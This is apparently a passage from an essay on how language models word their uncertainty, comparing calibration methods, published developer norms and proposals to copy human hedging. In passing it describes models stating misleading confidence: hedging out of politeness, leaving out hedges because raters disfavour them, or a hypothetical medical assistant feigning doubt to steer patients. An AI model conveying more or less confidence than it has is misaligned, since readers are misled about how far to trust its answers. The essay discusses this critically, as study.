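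With agreement as the measure, rewriting cut the wording's calibration error by 45% to 59% on the three question sets when the correction came from the same set. Yeh and colleagues also report better "faithfulness", but by that they mean how little a reader would be surprised to learn whether the answer was right. They adjust the wording to match accuracy, which can move it away from the model's internal confidence.

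This method sets the confidence before the wording, much as a model can judge a user's conduct before choosing a tone. Separating the steps should make it easier to keep tact from changing the stated confidence. But high-confidence answers tend to get phrases such as "without a doubt", which could sound brusque in a correction, so the rewriting model would need separate instructions to be kind.

In all three methods, another model stands in for the reader.

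| Method | Who judges how sure the words sound | Check against people |
|---|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | A small model trained to imitate a simulated reader | Human readers' forecasts closely matched simulated ones |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Correlations of 0.67 for short answers and 0.68 for longer texts |
| Yeh and colleagues | Three small open models, shown human ratings as a guide | Correlation of 0.85 |

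These checks are encouraging for hedges in neutral statements but less informative about polite hedges. Yeh and colleagues collected their ratings by adding hedges to sentences that don't correct the reader, such as "The neighbour is home" and "The movie is good". People read "possibly" as a higher probability before deafness than before insomnia, so a single rating can't be right for both. If a method used such ratings for bad news, people who took the hedge as tact could think the model was surer than intended.

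### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published norms already distinguish tact from false modesty. The May 2024 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public guide to how its models should behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The rewards for the uncertainty marker put the four kinds of answer in the same order. By this ranking, a polite hedge on a right answer is a small fault compared with a missing hedge on a wrong one.

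The 2025 editions tell a model to mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. They also reject flattery and require the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. Under these rules, a model may address a nervous user more gently than a confident one, but it should give both the same facts.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. It asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude should be calibrated and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The constitution rules out white lies and treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, as a failure of honesty. Claude may still choose what to emphasize and frame it with compassion.

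A model that is certain a date is wrong but writes "the date may be wrong" would seem to break the norm of conveying its actual confidence. A colleague used to such phrases may recognise "may" as a convention and not be misled, but someone reading a translation might take it literally. "Thanks for checking, but the date is wrong" is courteous without understating the model's confidence. Even if a developer publishes this norm as an aim, the reward model it trains with can score other behaviour higher.

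### Should models copy human conventions?

Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should follow human ways of expressing uncertainty more closely, an aim they call anthropomimetic uncertainty. People already know how to read "probably". Words also suit vague doubt better than numbers, since "65%" suggests a precision that the model may not have. The researchers think that people will treat chatbots somewhat like people in any case and that familiar signals of doubt would make this less risky, but they don't want models to seem more human.

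Human conventions include hedging out of politeness. A model that copied them fully would hedge to superiors and soften bad news, and some readers would learn very little from its hedges. Ulmer and colleagues don't seem to want that. They ask for models to use similar expressions for similarly likely events in every conversation, and they treat the influence of rank and setting on models' confidence as a bias. But they also want models to adapt to each user's knowledge and tolerance of risk. A developer could meet both demands by having the model vary how much it explains, or whether it uses words or numbers, while keeping the meaning of each hedge fixed.

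Zhou and colleagues want designers to do more than make models imitate human language. They found that raters disfavour hedges, so a model trained on people's preferences can learn to leave them out even when it is uncertain. They propose that models express uncertainty in ways that prompt readers to think and to rely less on the model. A model would express uncertainty without being asked, make unhedged statements only when it is confident, and apply a stricter standard where mistakes are dangerous. Since readers take unhedged statements as confident, this would correct a common and harmful misunderstanding.

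Hedging to influence behaviour is different from hedging to report doubt. If an AI medical assistant is 97% sure of a dose but writes "I'm not certain" so that patients will check, its stated confidence is as misleading as if it had hedged out of politeness. A developer could avoid this by having the model state its confidence and give the reason to check separately: "I'm confident about this dose, but a mistake would be serious, so please confirm it with a pharmacist."

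Zhou and colleagues also suggest training on podcasts, news transcripts and conversations between peers, so that models learn a wider range of markers. Those sources would probably contain many polite hedges too. Training on them could lead models to hedge more often but make their hedges harder to interpret.

The argument for a separate signal, such as the uncertainty marker or a confidence score, is that the prose can then be courteous without having to convey confidence. A model could write with the deference a Japanese business email requires and still report a confidence of 0.97 beside the text. Developers can train the signal on whether the model's answers are correct, and software can act on it.

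A confidence score helps only readers who see it and know what it means. Someone who copies a model's paragraph into a report may leave out the score, and a reader who sees "perhaps" next to "97%" has to decide which to believe. Preference training could also distort the score if raters see it and mark down answers that admit doubt. The reward models that Leng and colleagues studied already favoured high confidence scores over low ones.

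For ordinary conversation, a compromise seems better than any of these aims alone. A model could reserve a few explicit phrases, such as "I'm not sure", for real doubt, and express courtesy through thanks, sympathy and acknowledgement. Its language would be familiar without the usual ambiguity. It could also give a confidence score for software or anyone who wanted one. The medical letters used a similar approach.

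The training studies described here used mostly trivia, science, mathematics and reading questions, and none varied the user's rank or feelings. To test whether a model can be both courteous and honest, researchers could train one model with a Brier reward alone and another with that reward plus ratings of tact, then have each correct the same mistake for a boss, a friend and a distressed stranger. If the second model's stated confidence stayed the same for all three, and readers still found it kind, courtesy and honesty would be compatible in practice.
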